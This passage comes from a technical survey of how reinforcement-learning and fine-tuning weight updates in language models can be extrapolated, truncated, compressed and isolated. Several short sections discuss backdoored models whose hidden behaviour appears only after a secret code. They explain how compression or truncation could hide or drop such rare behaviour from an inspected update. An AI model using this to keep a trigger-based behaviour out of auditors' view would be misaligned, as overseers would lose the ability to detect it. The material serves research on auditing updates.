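where $v$ is the average, over the model's correct answers, of the direction that makes an answer more likely. The factor in front only doubles from 0.5 to 1 as $p$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and doubles again by 0.8. If $v$ barely changes, training keeps pushing the same way. The proof assumes that the directions behind $v$ change little while the weights stay near their starting values, and this assumption does much of the work.

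Training can push the weights steadily in one direction even if successive RL gradients have almost nothing in common, as Mukherjee and colleagues found. Suppose each step consists of a random part of length 1 and a shared part of length 0.1. Two steps then have a cosine similarity of about 0.01. The shared parts add up in proportion to the number of steps, but the random parts grow only with its square root. Both totals have length 10 after 100 steps, but after 1,000 steps the shared part has length 100 and the random part about 32. Longer runs should therefore look straighter.

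Wang and colleagues attribute the linearity to noisy rewards, which they think prevent the model from learning rare patterns. To test this, they added noise to SFT by randomly flipping the sign of the loss on some tokens. The median $R^2$ rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell with more noise. The rise supports a role for noise, but the noisy SFT runs were still much less linear than RL.

### Predicting later weights from early ones

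The simplest prediction draws a line through two checkpoints, from steps $t_0$ and $t_1$, and follows it to a later step $t$:

$$W_t = W_{t_0} + \frac{t - t_0}{t_1 - t_0}\,(W_{t_1} - W_{t_0})$$

When Wang and colleagues extrapolated from checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME24 rose until about step 900 and then declined, as errors in the estimated slope grew with distance. To limit these errors, they alternated between real training and prediction. Cycles of 20 real steps and 100 predicted ones reached 38% after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training, which is the 6.1-fold speedup the paper reports. Reaching 40% took cycles of 100 real and 100 predicted steps, with a speedup of only 1.6-fold.

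AlphaRL, by Cai and colleagues, predicts only the strongest direction of each matrix's update. It extracts and rescales this direction at several early checkpoints, fits a linear relation between its output side and the model's accuracy, and solves for the vector that should give full accuracy. Applied after 40% of a GRPO run, it raised the average on six benchmarks from 45.3% to 49.4%, compared with 51.5% for the full run. The paper reports this as 96% of the final performance, but the checkpoint already had 88%. AlphaRL closed two thirds of the remaining gap with GRPO, nearly all of it with DAPO, and less than half with RLOO.

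Two features of AlphaRL make these results look better than they should. It fits the relation using accuracy on the MATH-500 test problems, which are also one of the six benchmarks. It also defines its target relative to the accuracy of the fully trained model, which would be unknown in a run that stopped early.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, take another approach, called RELEX. For each matrix they record the update after every early step, flatten each one into a long row of numbers, and stack the rows. The strongest component of this stack is a single direction $v_1$ in the space of all the matrix's weights. RELEX measures how far the update has moved along $v_1$ at each step, fits a line to these distances, and extends it:

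$$\hat W_T = W_0 + (aT + b)\, v_1$$

"Rank-1" here means that the path follows a straight line, but the update can still have any rank. If every step added the same full-rank matrix $D$, the path would have rank 1 and the update would have full rank. RELEX therefore reduces the compute needed for training but not the size of the update, since $v_1$ has as many entries as the weight matrix.

Wei and colleagues compared the methods on MATH after 15 to 20% of a 500-step GRPO run:

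| Model | Base | Full RL | AlphaRL | Line through two checkpoints | RELEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 67.3% | 70.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 80.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 85.0% | 87.2% | 87.4% |

RELEX did best, but simply extending a line through two checkpoints, without selecting a direction, came within 0.2 to 2.8 points of it. Most of the benefit seems to come from continuing along the path training was already taking.

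With 50 observed steps, all three models were less accurate at predicted step 1,000 than at step 500, and the 8B model fell from 84.7% to 22.7%. These results contradict the abstract's claim that accuracy continues to improve up to 20 times beyond the observed steps, for instance from 50 steps to 1,000. Observing more steps helped the 8B model at long range but hurt the 4B model, so the best number to observe has to be found by testing. All three models are Qwen models trained on mathematics.

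NExt, a 2026 method by Zhipeng Chen and colleagues, does not assume a straight line. According to Wei and colleagues, it trains a predictor on the paths of LoRA adapters so that it can follow curves. Wei and colleagues did not test NExt, but they did try replacing the line in RELEX with a small neural network. The network worked about as well as the line, scoring 72.1% instead of 71.6% for the smallest model, while a cubic curve scored 0.1%.

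### A baseline for straight paths

Wei and colleagues support their claim of a simple path with two measurements, both of which need to be compared with a baseline. The movement along $v_1$ fits a straight line with an $R^2$ above 0.98 in most matrices, and in one representative matrix $v_1$ accounts for 81% of the variation in the five strongest components.

Suppose every step moved the weights by the same distance in a fresh random direction. In a space with millions of dimensions, random steps are almost exactly at right angles, so the inner product of two updates depends only on how many steps they share:

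$$\langle \Delta\theta_s, \Delta\theta_t \rangle \propto \min(s, t)$$

The strongest component of such a path follows a quarter of a sine wave, $\sin(\pi t / 2T)$, where $T$ is the last step. That curve is nearly straight. The last column of this table follows from the formula, and the middle one contains the measurements for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

| Quantity | Measured | Random steps, no trend |
|---|---|---|
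| $R^2$ of a line fitted to movement along $v_1$ | above 0.98 in most matrices | 0.96 |
| Share of $v_1$ in the five strongest components | 81% | 84% |
| Cosine between predicted and real update, step 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| The same at step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Length of predicted update relative to real one, step 100 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| The same at step 500 | 2.70 | 2.47 |

The predictions in the last four rows use only the first 75 steps. A path with no trend would produce nearly the same numbers, so the straight line and the dominant component are very weak evidence that RL follows a simple path.

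Accuracy is better evidence, because the predicted model improved from 67.8% at step 100 to 71.6% at step 500, which random movement wouldn't achieve. A small useful trend mixed with much larger random movement would explain both results. It would also fit the higher $R^2$ of individual weights in Wang and colleagues' work, if their runs were long enough for the trend to stand out.

For anyone who hopes to inspect an update, the cosine of 0.35 matters more than the score. At step 500, the predicted update moves about as far as the real one in the real update's direction, but it also has a perpendicular component 2.5 times as long. An explanation of the predicted weights would mostly describe changes that training never made, even though the two models solve the same number of problems.

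### What the discarded directions do

Ye and colleagues tested whether the weaker directions of the update are only noise by removing them during training, using periodic rank-1 substitution. Every ten steps of GRPO, they computed the total update since the start, kept only its strongest direction in each matrix, and continued training from there. They tried this on a Qwen model with an arithmetic puzzle and a Llama model with GSM8K. Both models earned clearly lower rewards during training than with ordinary GRPO, but scored only slightly lower on test problems.

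Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions help the model fit its training problems without making it better at new ones. They call this implicit reward overfitting. They may be right, but a training reward and a test score can also differ for other reasons, such as how the answers are sampled. Scoring both models on the training problems and new ones under identical conditions would distinguish between these explanations.

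The weaker directions did matter for other abilities. Safety scores fell markedly after periodic substitution. Ye and colleagues then truncated models just once, after training, and tested them on following instructions, general knowledge and safety. In four models trained with RL, 15 of 16 scores fell, by 2.6 to 7.2 points. A fifth model, which had also been trained with SFT, improved on three of its four scores.

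Qwen2.5-7B-R1 is the most informative case because the table also includes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be its starting model:

| Benchmark | Starting model | Full update | One rescaled direction per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 78.7% | 78.2% | 74.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.6% | 74.3% | 71.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 45.0% | 52.9% | 49.6% |
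| SafetyBench | 78.3% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

On MMLU-Pro, the truncated model keeps 94% of the full model's accuracy but only 58% of its gain over the starting model. On the other three benchmarks, it falls further below the starting model than the full model does. Ye and colleagues say that the weaker directions maintain these abilities. But the starting model had these abilities before any update, so the remaining direction must be harming them. Either the weaker directions normally counteract this harm, or rescaling causes it by making the remaining direction several times too strong. Truncating without rescaling would help show which explanation is right.

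### Shrinking the whole update instead

Some edits only weaken the tail of an update, without deleting it. Timber, the method by Taiqiang Wu and colleagues, keeps as many directions as the update's effective rank and multiplies the rest by a factor such as 0.2. Altaf compared it with a much simpler edit, which shrinks every direction of a matrix's update equally. He tested both on all 1,319 GSM8K problems with Qwen3-0.6B, giving the model eight attempts at each:

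| Edit to the update | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 85.1% |
| Timber, tail × 0.2 | 62.3% | 85.3% |
| Cutoff at the stable rank, tail × 0.5 | 62.9% | 86.9% |
| Whole update × 0.75 on average | 65.8% | 87.8% |

Timber changes little of the update, because the tail it edits contains only 1.1% of the energy. The cutoff at the stable rank affects far more of the update. Altaf compared this cutoff with shrinking all directions evenly until the update was equally small. Even shrinking gained 3.4 points over the unedited model, while the cutoff gained 0.6. Someone who had tested only the cutoff could have credited its small improvement to the removal of noisy directions.

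A smaller update isn't better in general. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, shrinking the whole update evenly lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points, but the drop was within the margin of error. The experiment covers only one small model, but even shrinking is an easy control to run, and it applies to any method meant to find the important directions.

Removing every direction below the stable-rank cutoff, which together held 59% of the update's energy, lowered the score on the first 300 GSM8K problems by 4.2 points. Altaf did not rescale what remained, so this tests the strong directions at their trained strength.

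### Controls for a truncation claim

If a model still scores well after its update is truncated, the remaining directions are sufficient for the tested behaviour at the strength used in the test, but stronger claims need further comparisons.

- **The base model and random directions.** The base score shows where the scale starts. A random rank-1 matrix of the same norm shows whether the chosen direction matters or any small disturbance would do. Cai and colleagues compared the update's own directions with each other, which is a weaker test, because all of them came from training.
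- **Even shrinking or stretching.** Scaling the full update over a range of factors shows how much of the effect comes from size alone. The truncated update needs the same range, including its trained strength.
- **The remainder on its own.** If the model still has the new behaviour after losing only its strongest directions, they were sufficient but not necessary, and an engineer could not remove the behaviour by removing them.
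- **Abilities that training did not target.** These need scores from the base model as well as the trained one, because a truncated model can lose abilities that it had before training.
- **Rare behaviours.** A habit that appears in one answer in 1,000 has a 61% chance of never appearing in 500 test answers. The hidden-topic models of Goel and colleagues behave normally until a prompt opens with the secret code, so an average score would reveal nothing about whether truncation had kept or removed the hidden behaviour. Testing for this requires planting a known rare behaviour during training and prompting for it directly after truncation.

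## Compressing a finished update

Companies that host many fine-tuned versions of one model would like to store the original once and keep only a small file for each version. An exact file restores every weight of the deployed model, bit for bit, so earlier test results apply to the restored copy. An approximate file can be much smaller, but it produces a different model, which needs its own tests. It may also lack the change that someone inspecting the update is looking for, whereas an exact file contains everything that training changed in the stored weights.

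### Exact patches

RL systems often train on one group of machines and generate answers on another, which needs new weights every few steps. PULSESync, the method of Miahi and Belilovsky, sends only the bf16 values that changed, which is about 1% of them per step because rounding hides the other changes:

1. Compare each bf16 weight with its previous value, bit by bit.
2. List the positions that differ and the new value at each.
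3. Replace each position with its distance from the previous one, which is a smaller number, and run a general-purpose compressor over the result.
4. On arrival, unpack the patch and overwrite the weights at those positions.

Sending new values instead of differences avoids rounding errors. If a weight goes from 1 to 0.001, the difference is −0.999, which bf16 rounds to −1. Adding that to the old weight would give 0.

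For a model with seven billion weights, a full copy takes 14 GB and the patch for one step takes about 140 MB. The saving depends on the learning rate. In a benchmark at a rate of 0.000003, the default compressor made the files 79 times smaller, reducing them to about 180 MB. In live training over the public internet at a third of that rate, patches averaged 108 MB. Each patch included a checksum of the finished weights, and every transfer passed the check. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu and colleagues tested a similar method on a 30B model and also found identical weights after every synchronisation. With a 106B model on a slow network, their method cut the transfer time from 45.6 to 2.3 seconds.

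An update from a whole training run is less sparse, and recording which weights changed becomes a larger part of the cost. A patch can list the positions, at four bytes each, or include a map with one bit for every weight in the model. If a share $\rho$ of the weights changed, the size of the patch relative to a full bf16 checkpoint is

$$\text{with a list: } 3\rho \qquad\qquad \text{with a map: } \rho + \tfrac{1}{16}$$

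Suppose RL changed 20% of seven billion weights. The 1.4 billion new values take 2.8 GB at two bytes each, and a map with one bit per weight takes 0.875 GB. The total is 3.7 GB, about a quarter of the checkpoint. A list of the changed positions would take 5.6 GB at four bytes each, before adding the values. The list is smaller than the map only when fewer than about 3% of the weights changed, as in a single step. Keeping the patch from every step would take even more space, since 100 patches of 140 MB already take as much as the full model.

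After SFT that changed 90% of the weights, a patch with a map of the changed positions would be 96% as large as the checkpoint. For dense updates like this, *ZipLLM* (2025) describes a storage system that exploits how close the new values are to the old ones. It combines each old value with its new one using XOR, which writes 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. The neighbouring bf16 values 0.0200195 and 0.0201416 differ only in their last bit, so the result is fifteen zeros and a one. A general-purpose compressor then shrinks the long runs of zeros.

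Published results for successive pretraining checkpoints indicate the possible savings. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports files as small as 38% of the original size using XOR and a simple compressor. *ULPack* (2026) reports 41% to 82% using XOR and a stronger compressor, depending on the model and the distance between checkpoints. Restoring a checkpoint from an exact difference also requires the starting checkpoint. If each file stores only the change from the previous checkpoint, losing one makes the later ones unusable, so *ZipNN* (2024) recommends saving a full copy periodically.

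### Keeping the strongest directions

Approximate methods give up exact recovery of the update for smaller files. *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals* (Ryu, Seo and Yoo, 2023) uses SVD to split each matrix's update into directions and keeps the strongest. Some matrices need more directions than others, so the method divides a fixed amount of storage among the matrices to reduce the total squared error. It then rounds the numbers in the kept directions to 4 bits.

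A direction in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix consists of one input vector and one output vector, with 8,192 numbers between them if the strength is folded into one of the vectors. In bf16, the storage is:

| What is kept | Numbers | Storage | Share of full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 16.8 million | 33.6 MB | 100% |
| Rank 1 | 8,192 | 16 KB | 0.05% |
| Rank 16 | 131,072 | 262 KB | 0.8% |
| Rank 128 | 1.05 million | 2.1 MB | 6.25% |

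Ryu and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned separately for eight language tasks. With an average of about 256 directions per matrix, the file shrank from 1.36 GB to 84 MB and the average score fell from 89.4 to 89.2. With about eight directions, the file shrank to 3.9 MB. The model's score on judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 96.3% to 95.2%, but its score on a test of logical inference fell from 90.1% to 47.7%. The inference task needed much longer training, and the researchers suspect that its larger update was harder to compress.

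Truncating an RL update to rank 1 reduces it to 16 KB per matrix of this size. This truncation largely preserved mathematics scores, but Ye and colleagues found that it damaged other abilities.

### Storing one bit per weight

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, took the opposite approach and kept something about every weight. For each one, BitDelta stores whether training raised or lowered it, and for each matrix it stores a single scale $\alpha$:

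$$\hat\Delta = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\Delta) \qquad\qquad \alpha = \text{average of } |\Delta_{ij}|$$

If a matrix contains the changes 0.001, −0.003 and 0.002, BitDelta replaces them with 0.002, −0.002 and 0.002. The average size of the original changes, 0.002, is the value of $\alpha$ that minimizes the squared error. BitDelta then adjusts the scales so that the compressed model's outputs match the fine-tuned model's on 800 short passages of web text. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) found that even slight changes to the average can reduce performance.

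BitDelta stores the sign of each weight's change, plus one scale for the whole matrix. At one bit per weight, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 2.1 MB, the same as storing the update's 128 strongest directions in bf16. Which works better depends on how concentrated the update is in a few directions. If the changes were random numbers from a bell curve, the signs and scale would capture 64% of their energy, and the 128 directions about 11%. Real updates are more concentrated, but their long tails of weak directions still favour BitDelta.

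On Llama 2 7B Chat, BitDelta scored 20.2% on GSM8K, compared with 22.7% for the original fine-tune and 13.6% for the base model. Keeping 16 directions of the update gave 7.1%, lower than the base model.

BitDelta has no symbol for an unchanged weight. Its formula treats a change of zero as negative, so it lowers every unchanged weight by $\alpha$. Few weights are exactly unchanged after SFT, but if an RL update left 80% of weights unchanged, most of the changes in the compressed version would be to weights that training didn't change. Adding a third symbol for zero would fix this but make the file somewhat larger.

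### Dropping changes at random

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", is the simplest of these methods. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each weight's change to zero with probability $p$ and multiplied the surviving changes by $1/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.9$, a random tenth of the changes survive, each ten times as large. The file can store just the surviving values and the random seed used to regenerate their positions.

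The rescaling keeps the average effect the same. Each output of a matrix is a sum over its inputs, and training changes it by $\sum_j \Delta w_j x_j$. After DARE, the expected change is

$$\sum_j (1-p)\cdot\frac{\Delta w_j}{1-p}\, x_j = \sum_j \Delta w_j x_j$$

The actual change varies around this with variance

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j (\Delta w_j x_j)^2$$

Whether the variation is harmful depends on how the change in an output is spread across the weights. Suppose 1,000 weights each add 0.001 to an output, for a total of 1. If DARE drops 90% of them at random and multiplies the rest by ten, the total is about 1 ± 0.09. But if a single weight provided the whole change, DARE would delete it nine times out of ten and otherwise make it ten times too large. The error is also large relative to the total when positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If 550 weights add 0.001 and 450 subtract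 it, the total is only 0.1, but the error is still about 0.09.

DARE randomly removed 90% of the changes from SFT models, and 99% from the 70B WizardMath model, with little effect on their scores. This is good evidence that those updates were redundant rather than confined to particular weights. If the new skill had depended on changes to a particular 1% of the weights, random removal would have erased most of those changes. Keeping only the largest changes usually worked worse than DARE, so the many small changes must also have contributed.

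The changes are redundant in the sense that they work together, and DARE can replace them all with an amplified random sample. The dropped 90% still contributed to the model's performance, since dropping just 30 or 40% of the changes without rescaling noticeably lowered it. At $p = 0.9$, the amplified sample is about 3.2 times as long as the original update and has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it. Someone reading it weight by weight would see a small, random subset of the changes at ten times their original size.

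DARE failed on the 7B and 13B versions of WizardMath at $p = 0.99$. Yu and colleagues also found that it becomes unreliable when individual weights change by more than about 0.002, because the random error grows with the size of the update. Subtracting the wrong base model can also make the differences too large. WizardCoder-Python-13B descends from Code Llama, and most of its weights differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002. When the researchers subtracted the more distant Llama 2 instead, many differences exceeded 0.01, and dropping only 10% of all the differences lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 63.4% to zero.

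### Giving the strongest directions more bits

*Delta-CoMe* (Ping, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines low rank with low precision. It stores the two strongest directions of the update with 8 bits per number, the next 32 with 3 bits, and as many others as will fit with 2 bits. Stronger directions get more precision because errors in them do more damage.

In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the space needed to store 128 directions at 16 bits can instead hold 1,002 directions at mixed precision: the first two at 8 bits, the next 32 at 3 bits and another 968 at 2 bits ($2 \times 8 + 32 \times 3 + 968 \times 2 = 128 \times 16$). On GSM8K, a 7B mathematics model scored 43.3% with the 128 directions at 16 bits, 53.6% with this mixture and 55.2% uncompressed. Storing many directions roughly therefore worked better than storing a few accurately, which is further evidence that the tail of an SFT update matters.

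Across eight tests of 7B models, Delta-CoMe averaged 53.2%, BitDelta 49.3% and low-rank truncation 47.8%, compared with 53.5% for the uncompressed models. All three methods compressed the updates to one-sixteenth of their original size. Ping and colleagues chose Delta-CoMe's mixture of bit widths using GSM8K, one of the eight tests, so its score on that test may be slightly inflated. With compressed updates, one 80 GB GPU could hold 50 versions of Llama 2 7B, compared with fewer than eight uncompressed.

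### Heavily trained and reasoning models

These early successes came from models with small updates. *D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that the weights of newer models had changed by 0.002 to 0.004 on average, compared with less than 0.0008 in most of the models from the earlier papers. To isolate the effect of longer training, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million mathematics examples. The average change rose from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and the older compression methods performed worse and worse.

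Doubling every entry of an update doubles the error from low-rank truncation or BitDelta. The error stays the same relative to the update but doubles relative to the base model's weights, which haven't changed. This would explain why compression can make a model worse than it was before fine-tuning, instead of just removing some of what it learned.

D-QRELO first stores the signs and a scale, as BitDelta does, then calculates what they got wrong and stores the strongest directions of that error. Its files are one-eighth of the original size in the main tests. The table shows accuracy for two base models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model:

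| Version | Qwen 14B, HumanEval | Qwen 14B, MATH | Qwen 14B, AIME24 | Llama 8B, MATH | Llama 8B, AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.6% | 64.2% | 6.7% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Full update | 77.4% | 92.3% | 61.7% | 89.6% | 44.2% |
| BitDelta (1/16 size) | 73.8% | 21.0% | 0% | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Delta-CoMe (1/8) | 66.5% | 87.7% | 47.0% | 45.4% | 5.8% |
| D-QRELO (1/8) | 77.4% | 91.4% | 57.5% | 79.1% | 23.8% |

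After compression with BitDelta, the Qwen model still did well on HumanEval but could no longer solve any AIME24 problems, so testing only on HumanEval would have missed the damage. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BitDelta because its files were half as large as the others, but that doesn't make its model usable. D-QRELO did much better, though the Llama model still lost almost half its accuracy on AIME24. Li and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell more on harder tasks. Long solutions also give small errors more chances to derail the reasoning.

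Across five other models, D-QRELO kept an average of 94% of the gain from training, Delta-CoMe 86%, low-rank truncation 64% and BitDelta 44%. Both reasoning models in the table were trained by SFT on another model's answers, so their results are weak evidence about updates from RL alone. RL updates are usually much smaller, which should make the absolute compression errors smaller too.

An alternative to compressing a large update is to train a small one from the start. Li and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter of about the same size as their compressed update on the same mathematics data. LoRA averaged 62.1% on two benchmarks, compared with 71.1% for D-QRELO and 51.8% for low-rank truncation. Since LoRA and truncation both produce low-rank updates, LoRA's higher score suggests that a better low-rank solution existed than the one truncation extracted from dense training. But in Ping and colleagues'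 experiments, truncation beat LoRA on programming. These results may underestimate LoRA, because both teams report a single peak learning rate for it, and Thinking Machines matched full fine-tuning with LoRA only after searching for the best rate.

### What each file contains

| Method | Size relative to full weights | Exact? | Performance kept | What a reader could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSESync, one RL step | about 1% | Yes | All | Position and new value of each changed weight |
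| Patch with map, 20% changed | 26% | Yes | All | The same, for the whole run |
| XOR and compressor | 38–82% in pretraining | Yes | All | Every change, after unpacking |
| Low-rank, rank 16 | 0.8% | No | Below the base model on GSM8K for Llama 2 7B Chat | 16 input and output directions per matrix |
| BitDelta | 6.25% | No | Most in chat models, 44% of the gain in heavily trained ones | Whether each weight rose or fell, with unchanged weights counted as falling |
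| DARE, 90% dropped | 10% | No | Nearly all if the update is small | A random tenth of the changes, each ten times too large |
| Delta-CoMe | 6.25–12.5% | No | Nearly all in older models, 86% of the gain in heavily trained ones | About 1,000 directions at the smaller size, most of them stored roughly |
| D-QRELO | 12.5% | No | 94% of the gain in heavily trained models | Signs, plus the strongest directions of the remaining error |

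The low-rank file sizes are for 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. None of the files is an explanation of what the model learned. Low-rank truncation leaves the fewest directions to examine, but it can also discard more of the update than the other methods.

### What an average score can miss

Liu and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B show how a good average can hide a serious loss. Their "adjusted average" covers four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and MT-Bench rates the quality of conversations out of 10:

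| Version | Adjusted average | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.5% | 13.6% | – |
| Chat model | 59.8% | 22.7% | 6.56 |
| Chat model, BitDelta | 59.9% | 20.2% | 6.47 |
| Chat model, rank 16 | 60.6% | 7.1% | 4.73 |

The rank-16 model has the highest average, although it lost over two thirds of the chat model's accuracy in mathematics and became much worse at conversation. The average doesn't reflect these losses because it mostly measures abilities that the base model already had, and deleting the whole update would also give a score of 60.5%.

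An average of the gains can hide a large loss on one benchmark. D-QRELO lost 6% of the gain overall but 27% of Qwen3-4B's gain on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The loss of a rare behaviour is even harder to notice, because ordinary test prompts may never trigger it.

Compression could also remove rare behaviour more readily than common behaviour. Suppose an update has a total energy of 100, and a behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase depends on one direction of strength 0.5. That direction holds 0.25% of the energy, so a method that minimises squared error could drop it with little increase in error. BitDelta adjusts its scales using web text, which would be unlikely to contain the phrase, so that step wouldn't reveal the loss either. The behaviour could survive, however, if it depended on a strong direction.

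Finding no sign of a hidden habit in a compressed update therefore doesn't show that the deployed model lacks it. Compression errors can also cause behaviour that the deployed model doesn't have. An approximate update can suggest where to look, but any finding needs checking in the deployed model, which an exact patch can restore.

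## Testing whether an update is separate from the rest of the model

Engineers can remove one new behaviour, such as a habit of flattery, and keep the rest of an update only if the update is usefully isolated. Whether dense training already produces such updates depends on three claims, each of which an experiment can test:

1. A small part of the update is enough to produce the new behaviour.
2. That part does little else, so removing it leaves other abilities intact.
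3. Updates for different behaviours use different weights or directions.

Evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the others. If ten behaviours depended on the same 1,000 weights, those weights might be enough to produce any of them, but resetting them to remove one behaviour would damage the other nine.

### Copying a few trained weights into the base model

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested whether a small part is enough, using a procedure called grafting. They fine-tuned a model, copied a few of the new weights into the original model and left every other weight at its pretrained value:

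$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{before}} + \gamma \odot (\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}})$$

Here $\gamma$ is 1 for each copied weight and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The copied values come from the finished update, without retraining.

The search for which weights to copy started with those that had changed most. It gave every weight a trainable score and adjusted the scores for 100 steps to improve the grafted model's performance on the task. Simply copying the weights that had changed most worked much worse when the set was very small.

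The model was RoBERTa-base, and each task required a single label, such as whether a film review is positive. Grafted models with fewer than 8,500 copied weights (0.01% of the total) averaged 91.3% on single-sentence tasks, compared with 92.0% after full fine-tuning. On tasks that compare two sentences, they averaged 80.9%, compared with 84.3% after full fine-tuning.

The paper's main result, that grafting recovers over 95% of performance, is a ratio of accuracies. On QNLI, where guessing scores about 50%, the graft reached 84.7% and the full update 88.0%, so the graft kept 91% of the gain over guessing. The changes that grafting left out also affected behaviour, since the grafted models gave a different answer from the fully fine-tuned ones on 11% of the two-sentence problems and were much less overconfident.

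The result also depended on the optimiser. The main experiments used SGD. Models trained on one task with AdamW contained no small graft that worked well unless training penalised the total distance the weights moved. This may be because Adam rescales steps, which spreads the change more evenly across the weights.

Another difficulty is that learning which weights to copy is a form of training. Lu and colleagues matched full fine-tuning just by learning which pretrained weights to delete, so a model can gain a skill without any fine-tuned values. Some of a graft's accuracy may therefore come from the search for which weights to copy. Running the same search on a random update of equal size would show how much.

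There is good evidence that a small part of an update can be enough in current language models, but also that many different parts can each be enough. DARE kept a random tenth of the changes in several SFT models, multiplied them by ten, and preserved the models' scores. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a dense network contains a sparse subnetwork that can match the whole network when trained alone. Finding that subnetwork usually takes repeated pruning, and Adewuyi and colleagues contrast this with their RL results, where they could pick a subnetwork at random. Adapters seem to contain redundancy too. *The Quest for Winning Tickets in Low-Rank Adapters* (Damirchi, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) reports sparse subnetworks within LoRA adapters that match the full adapters.

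This redundancy makes an update easier to compress but harder to isolate, because if many parts of the update can each produce a behaviour, deleting one part may not remove the behaviour.

### What else the chosen weights do

Panigrahi and colleagues also trained one RoBERTa model on eight tasks at once and learned a separate graft for each task. The grafts shared few weights, and each mostly helped its own task and closely related ones. For example, a graft for judging film reviews also helped with product reviews. Combining the grafts for a group of tasks kept about 70% of the gain on those tasks without giving the model the other skills. In this experiment, training with AdamW also produced task-specific grafts, even without the penalty on movement. They speculate that learning several tasks together makes the model more likely to keep them separate.

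This is some of the best evidence that dense training can separate skills, but it comes from adding weights to the base model. Testing whether a behaviour can be removed requires resetting one task's weights in the fully trained model and checking that only that task gets worse. The search also favoured narrow grafts because it scored each one on a single task, so including weights that helped only with other tasks would not have improved the score.

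Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tried removal in five Llama and Qwen models with up to seven billion weights. Some proposed defences assume that safety training uses its own directions, which later fine-tuning could avoid. To find candidates, the researchers subtracted each base model from its aligned version, which developers had trained to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. They took the $k$ strongest output directions of each matrix's difference as the columns of $U_k$. Any later update $\Delta$ then splits into a part along those directions and a remainder:

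$$\Delta = U_k U_k^\top \Delta + (I - U_k U_k^\top)\,\Delta$$

They fine-tuned the aligned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful answers, then removed the strong directions from the resulting update. If those directions were specific to safety, harmfulness should have fallen much more than mathematical accuracy, but the two fell together. Removing the strong directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, while reducing harmfulness by about the same amount. Using directions from training purely on safe answers didn't isolate safety either.

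In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned separately on mathematics and on harmful answers. Neither update had more of its energy in the candidate directions than in random ones. Keeping only the part of an update along the candidate directions tended to preserve more of both the mathematical skill and the harmfulness than keeping the part along random directions. The researchers conclude that the model is sensitive to these directions in general. But the difference was sometimes small or absent. When they kept 75% of the directions in Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5 was 3.66 with the strongest directions and about 3.55 with random ones. In a 1.5B Qwen model, the strongest directions gave 1.90, between the two random controls at 1.92 and 1.83.

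These experiments rule out a simple filter based on the strongest directions of an alignment update, but a search like the one used for grafting might still find a more selective set of weights. Shrinking the whole update uniformly would be a useful control here too.

### Training updates to stay apart

If dense training doesn't keep behaviours apart, developers could impose the separation. Panda, Isik and colleagues (2024), in *Lottery Ticket Adaptation*, introduced a method that does this in three steps:

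1. Fine-tune all the weights and record how far each one moves.
2. Select the 10% that moved furthest, and reset the whole model.
3. Fine-tune again, changing only the selected weights.

When the model learns another task, a variant called LoTTO updates only weights that training on the first task left unchanged. The researchers first trained Mistral-7B to follow instructions, then on a mixture of mathematics, science questions and database queries. Before the second round of training, the model had a win rate of 19.0%, which is how often GPT-4, as judge, preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's own.

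| Weights trained for instructions | Weights trained for the new tasks | Win rate afterwards | Average on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.5% | 75.0% |
| Selected 10% | All | 11.5% | 75.4% |
| Selected 10% | A selection from the other 90% | 15.9% | 73.8% |

The first row is strong evidence against natural isolation, because ordinary training on new tasks almost wiped out the ability to follow instructions. Training only selected weights in the first round, on instructions, preserved much more of this ability, even when the second round could change every weight. Storing the two updates in separate weights can't explain that improvement, since a dense second update also changes the weights that the first one used. Perhaps training fewer weights makes each change larger and harder to overwrite, but the experiment doesn't test this.

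The further rise to 15.9% fits the idea of separate locations better, although the last run also changed far fewer weights in the second round. Comparing it with a second update that was just as sparse but free to overlap with the first would distinguish the effect of location from the effect of changing fewer weights. The paper includes runs of both kinds, but never on the same task.

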